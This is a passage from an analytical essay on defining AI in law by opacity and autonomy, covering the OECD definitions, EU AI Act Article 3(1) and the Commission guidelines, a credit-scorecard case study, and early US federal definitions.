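# Defining regulated AI by opacity and autonomy instead of by intelligence

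## What must a legal definition of AI do, and what do opacity and autonomy mean?

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) needs a scope definition, which states which computer systems the law covers. Most scope definitions describe what AI is, list the uses that worry lawmakers, or set a threshold for what a system can do or how much computation went into training it. Another approach is to cover systems based on their opacity, which is roughly how poorly people understand them, and their autonomy, which is roughly how freely they act without people. Such a law could cover a credit-scoring model whose developers cannot explain why it rejects applicants, or a software assistant that spends a company's money without approval, without requiring a court to decide whether either is intelligent.

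The scope definition determines which firms have to comply with the law, or at least pay someone to find out what compliance involves. A firm whose product falls outside the definition has no obligations under the law, however dangerous the product is.

### Scope, tier and duty

Drafters usually set a law's scope in two steps. One provision states that the law applies to AI, and another defines AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes the two because the quality of the first depends on the second. On this view, lawmakers should apply a law to "AI" only if they can also define the term well.

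A law can use a property such as autonomy in three ways. It can use the property to decide which systems it covers, or to set a system's risk tier and so how strict the rules are. It can also require firms it already covers to keep the property within bounds. When a property determines coverage or risk tier, it is a trigger, meaning a fact about a system that brings legal duties into force.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, uses autonomy to set its scope, tiers and duties. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) sets out the relevant provisions. The Act's definition of an AI system, which sets its scope, refers to "varying levels of autonomy". Autonomy is one factor the European Commission weighs when deciding whether to change the list of high-risk uses. Developers have a duty to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.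 The Act also addresses opacity through a duty, by requiring that organisations deploying a high-risk system be able to interpret its output.

These jobs are easily confused. The Act's duty of human oversight for high-risk systems does not show that autonomy determines what the Act covers, because the duty does not apply to an equally autonomous system that no provision lists as high-risk.

### What makes a definition good law

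Schuett used EU and US law to derive six requirements for a legal definition. Some have constitutional weight. EU measures may not go further than their objectives require (the principle of proportionality), and people must be able to find out what the law demands of them (legal certainty). Similarly, under the US vagueness doctrine, a statute is invalid if ordinary readers have to guess at its meaning. Others are only good legislative practice.

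| Requirement | Meaning | Legal root | A definition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out systems that the law has no reason to regulate | Proportionality | "Able to achieve goals in the world" takes in game-playing programs |
| Not under-inclusive | It catches the systems that the law has reason to regulate | Effectiveness | The same wording leaves out a self-driving car that fails at its goal because it cannot reliably spot pedestrians |
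| Precise | A reader can tell clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty; vagueness doctrine | "Acts rationally" does not settle how often a system must choose the best action |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty; vagueness doctrine | "Artificial intelligence" looks plain, but popular culture leads readers to picture humanlike machines |
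| Practicable | Little effort and ordinary information settle the case | Good legislative practice | Under the Turing test, where a machine must pass for a person in written conversation, a court would have to stage the test in every case |
| Flexible | It survives technical progress | Good legislative practice | A rule on abusive images that names generative adversarial networks, a common image-making method in 2018, misses the diffusion models common by 2024 |

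The last example comes from Weitzel because Schuett considers existing definitions of AI flexible enough, given that some are decades old. Those definitions clearly fail only the first three requirements. Schuett rates their understandability and practicability as debatable, and concedes that all such ratings are subjective. The requirements also conflict, because a definition that names a technique is precise but soon out of date, and describing the technique more broadly makes the definition last longer but harder to apply.

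Courts often deal with imprecise words, but Schuett argues that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is an extremely vague term. Leaving the definition to judges would not remove the problem either, since the courts would have to develop case law that met the same requirements.

Many existing legal and policy texts define AI too broadly or not at all. Weitzel collected 100 laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and coded the wording of each by hand. About a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to include a cheap pocket calculator. Thirty-two of the documents do not define AI at all, including some binding laws and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first international summit on AI safety.

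These fractions are rough. Weitzel gathered the texts from news reports, tracking services and law firms' client alerts, and many of them are strategies or declarations, where a missing definition matters little. The calculator result also depends on reading the words literally, which a court might well refuse to do. But a firm has to decide now whether its scheduling software needs a compliance file, without knowing how a court would rule.

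The survey also shows which properties lawmakers already use to define AI. Autonomy or decision-making is the most common element, appearing in 54 of the 100 documents, followed by learning (46), output (42), likeness to humans (36) and inference (31), which here means working out from input how to produce an output. Opacity is not among the recurring elements that Weitzel analyses.

Weitzel doubts that any single definition will serve every purpose, and suggests that legislators choose which errors to accept along two axes, from over-inclusive to under-inclusive and from vague to specific. An over-inclusive definition burdens weak systems and favours large firms, which can absorb the cost. If the definition is too narrow, it misses powerful systems and encourages developers to build ones that fall outside it. Vague wording lets regulators respond to new products, but it deters cautious developers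 and attracts those who hope to exploit the uncertainty. Specific wording gives clearer guidance but can be laborious to read. To identify every high-risk system under the EU Act, for instance, a developer would have to consult international maritime conventions, because the Act refers to the rules on ships' equipment.

Weitzel would accept a broad definition for autonomous weapons, because missing a system could be catastrophic, but would prefer a narrow one for telemarketing. Schuett considers over-inclusiveness a legal defect that legislators are not free to accept. The two views are closer than they seem, because what counts as disproportionate depends on the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

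### The trouble with "intelligence"

Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Weitzel cites an article by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that collected 71 definitions and proposed another to unify them. If a statute defines AI by comparison with human intelligence, courts therefore have to resolve a dispute that psychologists have not settled.

What people call AI also changes over time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". In 1958 the computer scientist Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. When a machine beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it was merely fast, and Kasparov compared its intelligence to an alarm clock's. Weitzel describes a study that gives some experimental support for this "AI effect".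 Participants read about either trees or recent advances in AI, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the attributes that machines lack as more essential.

Schuett replies that the effect changes what people call AI but need not change the meaning of a definition already written into law. This is true of a definition with fixed technical content, but not of one like that of the UK's Office for AI, which in 2019 referred to tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". Because what people commonly think changes, a law using that definition would cover less as the technology became familiar.

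Definitions that avoid comparing AI with people also have difficulties. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, contrasts definitions based on human likeness with definitions based on rational action, and tests the rational-action definitions on linear regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Whether a regression program qualifies depends on how its goal is described. It arguably qualifies because it takes in data, optimises a goal and improves with more data. But it cannot choose which variables to consider, and it does not qualify if the goal is to form its own model of the world.

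Dahlke sees some merit in defining AI by human likeness, because human behaviour stays a steady point of reference while techniques change. This is a weak reason to use it in regulation. ELIZA, a chat program from 1966, looked for keywords and gave stock replies in the manner of a therapist. Its script took up a page and a half, yet it persuaded many users that it was intelligent, including some who knew it was a program. As Weitzel points out, lawmakers worry about powerful systems, and a test of human likeness covers weak programs that seem human but misses powerful ones that don't.

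### Opacity

A system is opaque, in the everyday sense, when people cannot see how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) still builds on the scheme. The causes are:

- secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the workings to itself
- lack of technical training, the gap between people who write code and people who do not
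- complexity, where machine learning at scale produces something that even experts cannot follow.

Burrell separated three kinds of opacity because each needs a different remedy. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model bought from a supplier. If the supplier will not show the model to the bank's regulator, an order to disclose it may be enough. If an applicant cannot read code, disclosure will not help them, but a plain-language explanation may. If the developers can see every number in the model and still cannot say why it turned down a particular applicant, neither remedy will work, because there is no explanation to disclose or simplify.

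Secrecy is a poor basis for deciding which systems a law covers, because a firm could create or end it at will and the law can deal with it directly by requiring access. For legal purposes, opacity is better defined as the degree to which specified people cannot explain or predict what a system does, even with access to it.

The words "stated people" are essential because opacity depends on who is trying to understand the system. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything relevant to explaining it at that time. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes that a computing system is opaque only to particular people, not in itself. In the loan example, the teller needs to know what to type into the income field and which output to pass on. The developer needs to know what happens in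 between and how to change it. An examiner who checks for discrimination needs different information from either of them. One model can therefore be clear enough to the teller while being opaque to the examiner.

A legislator who defines AI by opacity has to decide who must be unable to understand a system for it to count as opaque, and that choice largely determines how many systems the law covers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that are opaque in practice, because a given user lacks the skill to examine them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no user or developer can understand them. Most office software is opaque to ordinary users, so a law that used them as the test would cover far more than one limited to systems too complex for their own developers to understand.

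A system's opacity can also change over time. What a person can find out about it depends on money, hours and computing power, and Zednik expects better analytic tools to make some systems understandable. A system could therefore fall outside the law's scope because someone had published a better method for examining it, even if its code had not changed. Humphreys' standard is also too strict for a statute, since hardly anyone knows everything relevant about a large program. A law would need a degree of understanding that is good enough for some purpose, and the literature gives limited help with this. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that existing work has not adequately explained why, when and for whom opacity is a problem.

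Being able to explain a system is also different from being able to predict it. A programmer may be able to explain every rule in a chess program they wrote and still not know its next move, while an experienced user may predict a recommendation system quite well without knowing how it works. A law that treats both abilities as "understanding" will sometimes have to specify which one it requires.

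### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Their "user" can be another AI agent, so a system that asked a second system to approve every step would count as closely supervised even if no person was watching. A law about human control therefore has to define autonomy more precisely, as the degree to which a system acts without a human deciding or approving each step.

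Capability, unlike autonomy, is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone allows it to do so in use. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before every action, which makes it highly capable and barely autonomous. In the opposite case, an agent with only a calculator runs unsupervised in the background all day. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework by ExxonMobil staff for the company's own systems, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare the first kind of agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to get it signed off.

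Capability and autonomy are not completely separate. In the ExxonMobil framework, a system's capability limits the autonomy that the company may grant it, since it makes no sense to let a system run an operation that it cannot run. Schuett lists automated decision-making as a capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. But a firm can quickly change a system's autonomy without changing its capability, by adding or removing an approval step, so a law that measures only one of them will miss changes in the other.

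Automation means carrying out steps that a person has fixed in advance. A payroll program that pays staff every month without anyone approving each payment is automated but hardly autonomous, because someone decided every step when writing the rules. An agent told to cut the firm's travel costs is autonomous if it chooses which bookings to cancel. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that execute predefined workflows from agents that act independently, and suggests that the first kind may need little oversight.

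The line is blurred, however. The same paper's scale of autonomy begins with a system that performs "a single automated task". Weitzel argues that nearly all programs have some autonomy. When a user asks a computer to show a picture of a dog, for example, the program sets the colour of each of the screen's two million pixels without the user specifying it. A definition that requires only some autonomy therefore excludes almost no programs. Weitzel suggests requiring either "substantial" autonomy, which is still vague, or autonomy over a specific decision that matters, such as dismissing employees.

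Adaptiveness is a system's ability to change its behaviour by learning after it is deployed. A robot vacuum cleaner that improves its route each time it hits a wall is adaptive. A language model whose developers stopped training it before release is not adaptive, even if it runs an agent that works unattended for hours. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections and only suggests what to delete is adaptive but has very little autonomy.

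Adaptiveness can cause opacity, which is one reason people confuse them. *Update Opacity* (2026) deals with systems that give a different output for the same input after a change, leaving the user unable to say why. The change can come from learning in use, but also from a developer replacing a frozen model with a new version. A law that used adaptiveness as a proxy for opacity would therefore miss the opacity caused by ordinary software updates.

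### Five bases for a definition

With these terms in place, the ways to define regulated AI come down to five:

- Intelligence: the law covers machines that do things which would take intelligence in a person.
- Technique: the law covers systems that developers build in a named way, for example with neural networks.
- Capability: the law covers systems that can do a named thing, such as handle physical objects, or that pass a compute threshold (a limit on the arithmetic operations used in training), which serves as a proxy for capability because it is easier to check.
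- Use: the law covers systems that serve a named purpose, such as facial recognition for the police.
- Properties such as opacity and autonomy: the law covers systems according to how well stated people understand them and how far humans control each step.

A law can combine several of these bases. Schuett, who would start from the risks that a law is meant to reduce, gives the example of a rule for police facial recognition systems that use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Opacity and autonomy could likewise be added as conditions on a list of uses, or they could replace the list and be the only criteria. They would then have to meet all six of Schuett's requirements by themselves.

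## What do the OECD and EU definitions cover, and what do they miss?

The most common legal definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU adapted it for the AI Act. Both definitions mention autonomy but not opacity, and almost any program has enough autonomy to qualify.

Many other definitions also describe autonomy as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of official and academic definitions, finds this in South Korea's AI law, a Chinese national standard and the US standards agency's risk framework, among others.

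### The OECD definition in 2019 and 2023

OECD countries began work on a definition in 2018. They defined an "AI system" because it is more tangible for policymakers to work with than "AI". They included the definition in a 2019 recommendation. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the organisation's governing council revised the definition on 8 November 2023, partly to keep up with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In March 2024, the OECD published a memorandum on how to read the new wording (OECD, 2024).

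| Element | 2019 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Activity | The system can make predictions, recommendations or decisions | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content |
| Effect | Influences "real or virtual environments" | Can influence "physical or virtual environments" |
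| Autonomy | AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | No mention | AI systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD's *What is AI?*, a commentary that quotes the memorandum at length, explains the main changes. Developers write some objectives directly into a program, such as maximising the score in a game. Other objectives are implicit. A driving program may have a rule to stop at red lights but no stated aim of avoiding accidents, even though its designers had that aim. A language model picks up its objectives from the text it learns to imitate, and its engineers "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". The phrase "human-defined" fitted such cases badly, although the memorandum still traces every system back to a person who started its development.

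The OECD drafters dropped "human-defined", which allowed the definition to cover systems whose objectives even their developers cannot state. The text comes no closer than this to addressing opacity, but it still treats those systems the same as a driving program whose rules an engineer can read one by one.

The phrase about inferring "how to generate outputs" extends the definition to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data. Engineers usually use "inference" only for the later step, when a finished model turns an input into an output. Under the broader meaning, a model that never changes after release still counts as AI because the learning took place beforehand.

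The memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated a task to it. It sets no minimum. The sentence on autonomy also compares AI systems with one another and not with other software, so a system with hardly any autonomy simply sits at the low end of the range. (The UK government went further in 2023 and made autonomy and adaptiveness the defining characteristics of AI.)

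The OECD commentary covers in more detail how far people can vouch for a system. If a system keeps learning after its release, tests from before the release may no longer describe it. Its developer would have to show that every future version will be safe, whatever data it receives, which is considerably harder than testing a system that stays the same. Repeating the tests automatically at each update would help, for example by checking that a system certified as fair has not become biased. Showing that a simple system is safe may take less work than it would for a complex one, though a simple system can still be dangerous.

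These remarks concern prediction, which is part of what opacity means. A legislator could use them to justify stricter duties for systems whose future behaviour nobody can guarantee. The OECD did not do this itself. Its definition covers both simple and complex systems. In its commentary, the OECD advises that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular purpose, and concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. Optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into editable text, uses textbook AI methods, yet the public no longer thinks of it as AI.

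The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects existing definitions of AI agents and "agentic AI" and matches their features to the elements of the OECD's 2023 definition. A summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes single agents from agentic AI, which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for long periods with minimal supervision.

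The two differ partly in autonomy, but this does not affect coverage, since both already fall under the 2023 definition. The summary suggests that future classifications could separate systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, but it does not suggest separating them by how well anyone understands them.

### From a list of techniques to Article 3(1)

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) describes how the EU changed its original definition of AI, which was based on technique. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 with an annex listing the methods that counted as AI. The list included general statistical procedures and optimisation methods as well as machine learning. Critics objected that this would cover much conventional software. Others feared that a list would miss future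 techniques and doubted that officials could update it fast enough.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then removed the annex from its compromise draft. It moved the techniques into two recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, and named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final Act dropped that example and adopted most of the OECD's 2023 wording. Recital 12 still names both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have written down.

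Article 3(1) has seven elements. An AI system:

- runs on a machine
- operates with "varying levels of autonomy"
- may adapt after deployment
- has explicit or implicit objectives
- infers how to generate outputs from its input
- produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions
- can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

In the OECD text, autonomy appears in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ. The EU AI Act moves it into the definition itself, using the OECD's older phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which makes autonomy a condition that each system has to meet.

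### How the Commission reads autonomy

The European Commission approved its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, they are the most detailed official account of which systems the Act covers.

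Paragraph 20 of the Commission's guidelines makes autonomy a necessary condition, but under paragraphs 17 and 18 it is easy to meet. Only systems that work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention" fail it. A system passes even if a person enters the input manually, as long as the person does not manually control or exactly specify the output. An ordinary spreadsheet seems to pass, since a user enters a column of figures and the program returns a total that the user did not specify. The Commission does exclude ordinary spreadsheets later in the guidelines, but for a different reason.

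Poretschkin and Naeven point out that the Commission's wording allows two readings of autonomy. If a program that follows human rules has "exactly specified" outputs, it has no autonomy, and autonomy means much the same as inference. If such a program does have autonomy, the term means little more than automation, and conventional software has it too. On either reading, the autonomy condition excludes only systems that the inference condition would also exclude. The Commission writes that the two notions "go hand in hand" and that the capacity to infer is key to bringing about a system's autonomy.

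The list of outputs in Article 3(1) is another example of how little the degree of autonomy matters to the definition, because it covers recommendations and decisions equally. When a recruitment system suggests a candidate and a manager evaluates the suggestion, the Commission calls the output a recommendation. If the employer applies the suggestion automatically, the Commission calls it a decision. That difference may be the most important fact about the system for the job applicant.

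The adaptiveness criterion doesn't exclude any system either, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt. The OECD notes that later learning can undo earlier safety checks, but whether a system keeps learning doesn't affect whether the Act applies to it.

That leaves inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Both the Commission and the OECD take the word to refer mainly to the building phase. A system qualifies if its developers used an AI technique to build it, and ten paragraphs of the guidelines describe such techniques, from supervised learning to expert systems. The legislators removed the list of techniques from the Act, but much of it reappears in the recital and the guidelines.

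### What the exclusions turn on

Since nearly all the other elements fit ordinary software, the scope of the Act depends on what the Commission leaves out. It accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition. Paragraphs 42 to 51 describe four groups of excluded systems:

- Optimisation aids, which use machine learning to speed up established calculations. One example is a model that approximates turbulence and the physics of clouds inside a weather forecast. Another predicts traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate bandwidth.
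- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database, calculating an average from a survey or drawing a sales chart.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position by a formula.
- Simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

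Most of these examples are easy to accept. The Commission's reasons are less satisfactory, because they bring back the ideas the drafters had tried to avoid.

One reason is a system's age. According to paragraph 42, one sign that a system does only basic data processing is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". How long a system has been in use has little to do with whether it is safe or whether anyone understands it. The criterion also fits McCarthy's complaint that nobody calls a technique AI once it works. If long use can take a method out of the definition, today's neural networks could eventually fall outside it too, without becoming any easier to explain.

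In paragraph 45 of its guidelines, the Commission says that optimisation aids that adjust themselves may still fall outside the definition if the adjustments only improve computing performance. It contrasts this with adjusting a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". The guidelines do not explain what makes an adjustment intelligent, so developers have to decide that themselves, although the definition was supposed to make this unnecessary.

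Paragraph 49 of the Commission's guidelines brings capability back into the definition by excluding any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Taken literally, this would exempt a large neural network that forecasts share prices no better than the historical average, even if its developers didn't know how it reached its forecasts. The Commission probably meant something narrower, since its examples are all simple averages. But the exclusion as written depends on a system's performance, not its method, so a firm could apply it only after testing its system against a simpler one.

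The exclusions do not track opacity. The Commission excludes the cloud model in the weather forecast, which may be a neural network that its developers cannot explain. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, notes that such systems may fall outside the definition even when the process they model is complex. Yet the Commission includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from rules that doctors supplied and that another doctor could check.

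The boundary is also hard to draw consistently. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques in paragraph 39, then exclude the chess program, which works by searching. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was a much more powerful program of the same kind, yet the OECD commentary uses it as an example of a symbolic AI system and attributes its strength to its "prodigious ability to reason" about future positions.

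### Logistic regression and the credit scorecard

Credit scoring is the hardest practical case. The Act lists it as a high-risk use, so a lender's scoring system normally has to meet the strict rules if it is an AI system. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than current AI. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI. If it does not, the Act does not cover many of the systems that legislators meant to regulate by listing credit scoring.

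A logistic regression estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x stands for the facts about the applicant, w for the weight of each fact, and b for a constant. A developer chooses this formula in advance, and training only finds the values of w and b that best fit past loans.

Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale for such cases. It ranks systems that learn from data by how much of the final model the data determine, and it leaves out the logic-based systems that the Act also covers. The last column shows where each level falls if the guidelines do exclude regression.

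| Level | What the data determine | Example | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rules written by hand | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Probably not |
| 2 | A choice between prepared alternatives | Automatic selection of variables | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | The features in which the model represents its input | Neural networks | Yes |

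It is unclear whether the guidelines exclude regression. Paragraph 42 leaves out systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". It adds that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This conflicts with Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 42 also describes regression oddly. Fitting a regression involves optimisation, because the computer searches for the weights that produce the smallest error, but so does training a neural network. And a regression does not normally accelerate or approximate any other method.

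Paragraph 42 can therefore be read as excluding regression. But recital 12 describes inference as deriving a model from data, and fitting the weights to data arguably does that. If so, the definition begins at level 1.

Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers to see what the difference means in practice. A scorecard divides each fact about an applicant into bands and assigns points to each band. In one example from the paper, an applicant with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, one with a single such payment loses 13, and one with two or more loses 29. Every 20 points doubles the odds that a person will repay, so the 37-point gap between having no such payments and having two or more changes the odds by a factor of about 3.6.

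An algorithm drew the bands for one scorecard, at each step making the cut that best separated people who had defaulted from those who had not. Another automatic procedure then added variables one at a time for as long as they improved the predictions. Because the data shaped the bands, the researchers place this scorecard at level 3. They drew the other scorecard's bands by hand, looking at tables of default rates (for instance, 8.8% in the lowest income band and 4.4% in the highest) and moving the limits until the bands made sense. They also selected the variables themselves. Only the final regression learned from data, so this scorecard is at level 1.

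The scorecards performed almost equally well. The chance of rating a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one was 85.2% for the semi-automatic scorecard and 85.0% for the manual one. On a measure that gives more weight to the rare defaults, they scored 0.374 and 0.360, respectively. The semi-automatic scorecard falls within the Act's definition, but the manual one may not.

An applicant would have trouble seeing why, because both scorecards are tables of points that a clerk can add up on paper, and neither is opaque to someone who has the table. How a scorecard was built doesn't affect its autonomy either. That depends on whether the clerk can overrule the score, which matters under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, but not under the Act's definition.

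The levels can also depend on small details. Suppose an algorithm divides a scale from 0 to 100 into bands and can cut only at whole numbers. It has 99 options with one cut and 4,851 with two, which Poretschkin and Naeven regard as choosing from a prepared list (level 2). With five cuts it has more than 71 million options, and it becomes more realistic to say that the bands are constructed from the data. The law would have to draw a line somewhere between two and five cuts, and Article 3(1) gives no guidance on where.

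### Minecraft, Word and the pocket calculator

Weitzel argues that the definition covers almost every modern application. The video game Minecraft runs on a machine, calculates its world with some autonomy, and generates new content from a model of that world. Microsoft Word corrects its users' phrases, sometimes wrongly, and predicts how their sentences will end. Neither has to adapt to qualify, because the definition makes adaptiveness optional.

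The case for counting Word as AI is stronger than the case for Minecraft. Programmers wrote the rules that generate Minecraft's landscape, and recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Word's text prediction uses a statistical model of language, which counts as inference even on a strict reading.

The Commission answers the general complaint in paragraph 63 of its guidelines by noting that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The heavy duties fall on systems with a prohibited or high-risk use. Some lighter duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must know they are dealing with AI.

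This is nearly right, but Article 4 originally required all providers (the firms that develop AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, whatever the risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty is now light, but it still applies to a very large number of businesses, including any that use Word if Word is an AI system.

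Weitzel agrees that a broad definition matters mainly when a high-risk use is involved, but argues that the high-risk rules could spread to other software. The Act does not define where a system ends. For example, an app for hiring outdoor workers has a high-risk use. If it relies on a separate weather app to estimate how many workers an employer will need, a court might treat the two as one system, even if the weather app's makers have never heard of the hiring app. The same doubt applies to the shared code libraries and online services that most programs use. The boundary is even harder to find for an AI agent, because it may choose which outside services to call while it works.

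Weitzel writes that a pocket calculator would probably count as AI if a recital did not exclude systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", but recital 12 of the adopted Act contains no such wording. Weitzel's footnote cites the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the wording probably comes from somewhere in the drafting history. The exclusion Weitzel describes would apply where a system automates a calculation that people would otherwise do by hand and that they "fully understood". If adopted, it would have been a rare example of a law that uses human understanding to set its scope.

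The adopted recital excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". For example, it would exclude a tax authority's program that has grown over thirty years until no employee can follow all of it, because people wrote every rule. The wording that Weitzel quotes might not have exempted this program, because nobody fully understands it any more. Weitzel doubts that this wording would have worked anyway, since all computing, including the most advanced AI, consists of implementing formulas.

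### Autonomy and opacity elsewhere in the Act

Autonomy has more influence on other parts of the Act, which is also where the duties on opacity appear.

| Provision | Property | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(2) | Autonomy | One factor that the Commission weighs before changing the list of high-risk uses |
| Article 13 | Opacity | Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output |
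| Article 14 | Autonomy | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Annex XIII(e) | Autonomy and access to tools | One factor in deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" |

Under Article 7(2), the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it decides that the use has become more dangerous because software now acts without supervision. This process is slow and applies only to whole categories of use, so the Commission cannot single out one very autonomous product.

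Article 6(3) allows exceptions for individual systems. A provider can treat a system with a listed use as low-risk if the system does not materially influence a decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessor. In effect, a provider can have fewer duties if its system is less autonomous. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring systems.

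Articles 13 and 14 bind only the providers of systems already classified as high-risk, and it is unclear what would satisfy the duty to make output interpretable. The technical documentation must describe the relevance of a system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Weitzel objects that a large language model may have more than a trillion parameters and that individual ones may have no meaning. The Act does not say what a provider should do if nobody knows the parameters' relevance.

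Annex XIII concerns general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many systems. Providers have extra duties if their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and point (e) lists autonomy among these, alongside benchmarks and evaluations of capability. The provider of a highly autonomous model below the compute threshold could therefore acquire new duties, although the Act here treats autonomy as what a model can do in tests rather than the freedom a particular customer gives it.

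### The 2026 amendments and AI agents

Legislators left the definition unchanged when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The wording of Article 3(1) is the same as before in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

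The European Union's amendment did change the definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI inside a product such as a machine counts as high-risk. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A component that solely helps users, improves performance or automates a task with no bearing on safety does not qualify unless its failure would create such a danger. Automation alone is therefore not enough to make a component high-risk. The same law added a ban on systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which again regulates a use. It also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

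In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so it does not think agents need a separate one. An agent typically counts as a system because it combines a general-purpose model with an interface. The Commission calls its thinking preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. By contrast, *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that legal definitions misdescribe what makes an agent autonomous.

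The Commission is probably right that the definitions cover agents, because they are so broad. But they do not distinguish agents from less autonomous software. Suppose a company gives an assistant access to its bank account and lets it order supplies without approval. The assistant is an AI system, so the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation apply to it. If it deals with people or generates content, transparency rules apply too. But buying supplies is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 14's human oversight requirement does not apply. The assistant's legal category would stay the same if the company required approval for every purchase or removed any spending limit.

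## How does United States law decide which AI systems to regulate?

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. Congress, federal agencies and the states have each written definitions for their own purposes, so a program can count as AI under one law but not another. The older definitions describe what AI is, much as the OECD's does. Since 2023, lawmakers worried about the most powerful models have mostly turned to compute thresholds.

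### Three federal definitions

Congress wrote section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 to govern AI programmes at the Department of Defense, and other federal policies later borrowed it. It gives five descriptions of AI, and a system has to fit only one:

- It performs tasks under "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or it learns from experience.
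- It solves tasks that require humanlike perception, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
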